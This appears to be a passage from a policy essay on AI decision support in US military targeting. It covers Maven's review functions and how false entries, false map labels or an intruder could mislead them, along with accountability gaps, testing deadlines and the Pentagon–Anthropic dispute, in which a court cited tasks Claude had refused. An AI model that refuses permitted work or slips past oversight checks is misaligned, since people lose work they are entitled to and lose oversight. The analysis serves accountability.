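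The content of training probably matters more than its length. A lecture on automation bias won't tell an officer which outputs to doubt. It might be more useful for officers to practise naming the strongest reason to reject each recommendation, then looking for evidence of it. The assistant in *Adjust for Trust* did something similar when it presented arguments against its own advice. Even good training goes out of date when the model changes, because officers who have learned one model's weaknesses may not recognise those of its replacement.

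### Maven's new review functions

After the Minab strike, Palantir built functions into Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying factors and for inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to one unnamed person cited by the Los Angeles Times. The person said the functions have already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many flags were right or how many bad records the functions missed.

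Whether the functions provide an independent check depends on what they read, which Palantir has not made public. The possibilities differ a good deal.

| What the function reads | Would it have questioned the school's record? | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| The same database entry | Only if it flags old dates | Any false entry with a recent date |
| Analysts' remarks in other systems | Yes, if it found the 2019 remarks | Remarks that nobody wrote |
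| Recent satellite images | Probably, because of the play markings | Camouflage, or a building that looks the same whatever its use |
| Public maps and websites | Probably, because the school had its own website | False labels that outsiders post |

A function that reads only the original entry can catch contradictions within it, but it will repeat a falsehood that is consistent with the rest of the entry. Reading other sources would make its data more independent. The review would still share a supplier and platform with Maven, so an intruder who could alter Maven's recommendations might be able to alter the review too. The functions are therefore a better defence against neglected records than against tampering with Maven.

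On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon introduced an effort to use AI agents for something similar to an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a check could work well for a school that advertises itself, but the other side could manipulate it by labeling its own barracks as a clinic. A person would have to review each flag, so false labels would mostly waste time, which an army under attack may not have.

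An automatic review can also make people check less. Suppose officers catch half of bad records by themselves, and a new function independently catches 30 per cent. Together they catch 65 per cent if the officers keep working as before. If the officers relax and catch only 10 per cent, the total falls to 37 per cent, which is less than the 50 per cent they caught without the function. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before these functions existed, so they may well expect more of it now.

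The February target list would be a weak test of the functions, because the engineers knew about the school when they designed them. The Pentagon could instead have testers who don't work for Palantir run the functions on old records from other countries, using records whose errors it has already corrected.

### Who answers for what

A bad strike can involve the agency that kept the underlying record, the company whose software processed it and the commander who approved the strike. Each describes its own responsibility narrowly.

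| Party | What it controls | What it is responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | The target database and its replacement | By its own account, giving decision-makers the "best available intelligence" |
| Palantir | Maven's software | By its own account, neither the underlying data nor finding faults in it |
| Commander | Which targets to strike, and whether to order extra vetting | Under US doctrine, the decision to strike and the duty to tell military sites from civilian ones |
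| Pentagon leadership | Staffing, deadlines and which models to adopt | The conditions in which everyone else works |

Palantir says it supplies a tool and the customer makes the decisions. Louis Mosley, its head for Britain and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Paro and Yirak report in *Palantalk*, a critical newsletter, that the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the Minab inquiry inaccurate.

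There is a good argument for this position. Palantir can't send analysts to photograph every building in Iran, and a supplier answerable for all of a customer's data would either refuse the contract or demand control over the records. But the new review functions weaken this argument. Once a company provides software that looks for faults in intelligence, users will reasonably assume that an unflagged target has passed a test. The contract should state what the functions check, how often they miss faults, and who must act on a flag.

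The commander has the clearest duty but often the poorest view of the evidence. Extra vetting, in which officials review new imagery and disagreements about a target, is an "optional process" under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and the newspaper reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war. If so, the vetting either missed the school or didn't cover it.

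In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that Gary Corn, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, says an inquiry would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. That is a sensible legal question, but it can leave nobody answerable. A commander who used the official database and the approved software, within the time his superiors allowed, can argue he behaved reasonably. The agency can cite its other priorities, and Palantir can cite its contract.

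Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for every engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and requiring people to review each of those targets carefully at every stage. They also want the department to keep logs and readable records of the model's reasoning. The logs would help an inquiry trace a wrong label, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Unless the named person can get fresh evidence and halt the strike, the rule assigns blame without making a mistake less likely.

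### Which rules cover decision support

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers neglected such software because they assumed that a human who makes the final decision still exercises real judgement.

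The Pentagon says people remain responsible whatever tool they use. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The law of armed conflict applies to a strike recommended by decision-support software. The directive's critics want duties that apply before a strike, such as testing the software, training its users and recording how it reached a recommendation.

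Extending the whole directive to decision support would be clumsy, since people also use Maven to summarise cables and track supplies. The duties could instead apply whenever an output contributes to a decision to use force, even if it is a routine summary that somebody later puts in a target file.

International talks have left the same gap. The working definition of an autonomous weapon in the UN's Geneva talks covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so it excludes Maven. On 21 November 2026, Russian objections blocked a mandate for a binding treaty even on that narrower subject, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

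### Thirty days to field a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) support removing old barriers but argue that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

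Kane and Chaudhry point out that in May the department went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. If each supplier released four models a year, testers would face a new one every 11 days. In June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, made assurance (that AI should be reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry say the memorandum did not name an office to do this work or direct any money to it.

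In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent office for overseeing operational tests of weapons and other systems to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said this would remove duplication and save money. The individual services still run their own tests.

Thirty days may be enough to test a model on a large set of questions with known answers, but it isn't enough to learn from events. An office that learns one outcome a week would have about four, and noticing even a large fall in accuracy can take more than 100. The previous model's results can't fill the gap either. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark, HalluLens, on which frontier models hallucinated on 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries. Newer models may do better, but the wide range shows why each model needs its own test.

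Kane and Chaudhry also give advocates of speed a practical reason to support testing. Operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it, so the time saved by testing less could be lost in the field.

Congress has put one safeguard in statute, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to assess and oversee AI models across the department and to develop a standard framework for testing them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, because the department is already using models that the framework doesn't yet cover.

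For comparison, the European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk civilian systems, such as those that decide who qualifies for public benefits, to design them for human oversight. It specifies that overseers must be able to guard against automation bias. It will also require protection against data poisoning where appropriate. At least two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

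The Act is more specific than Directive 3000.09 about the person reading the output. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European equivalent of Maven used only for targeting. It also isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt both worked largely that way, so the Act might not cover an identical scheme in Europe.

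### The dispute over Claude

A government that relies on a commercial model also relies on the company that trains and updates it. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Talks collapsed, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designations let the government keep its contractors from using the company's products.

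In August a federal court in California struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and it remains in force. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to reach any government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

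The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, and that officers can't depend on software that may refuse a task during an operation. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage. Those restrictions are broader than the two at issue in the talks. US forces also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so the two sides may disagree about what the terms forbid.

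The argument for Anthropic is that a company may decide what it sells and for which purposes, and that it stated its limits openly. A customer who knows the terms can choose another supplier. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

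The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment. But the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Every company that trains and updates a model has similar power over it, so the risk of tampering applies to all eight suppliers on the secret networks. The court did not find that Anthropic had acted maliciously, and it held that the statute didn't require such a finding.

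When an AI system refuses a request because of a supplier's published restriction, the officer using it knows at once that he needs another tool, though people could die if he has no time to find one. If a hidden change alters a summary instead, he doesn't know that anything has happened. Banning a supplier over its terms removes the refusals but doesn't protect against hidden changes by the suppliers that remain.

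Governments can reduce that risk without settling who is right about Claude. They can keep a fixed copy of each model, require notice of every update, and run their own tests before switching versions. They would need to apply the same controls to their own administrators, who could alter a model's instructions as easily as a supplier could. These precautions take time and conflict with an order to field every new model within a month.

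### Speed and human approval

Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." The Pentagon's other defence is that delay is also dangerous. An army that identifies a launcher sooner may destroy it before it fires, and a faster warning might have kept the soldiers at Port Shuaiba in their bunkers. A safeguard that adds ten minutes to every decision will sometimes lead to deaths, and its advocates should include those deaths when they assess it.

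Critics at the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026 answered that human approval may not amount to control when targeting moves too fast to authenticate, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that examines human rights but cannot act on legislation, hosted the hearing. The critics' point doesn't contradict Hegseth's statement, because a human can make every lethal decision and still have no practical way to discover that the file is wrong.

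Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. The very high rate of strikes didn't produce a quick victory, though a slower campaign might not have done better.

The objection that safeguards cause delay is strongest for missiles in flight and launchers about to move, and much weaker for buildings. Planners had a reason to hurry on 28 February, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. But suppose a mandatory stop had held back 100 of the 1,000 opening targets because their evidence was too old. At 15 minutes per target, three analysts could have checked them in a little over eight hours while the other 900 strikes went ahead. A commander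 could still have overridden the stop for a missile site, with the decision recorded under his name.
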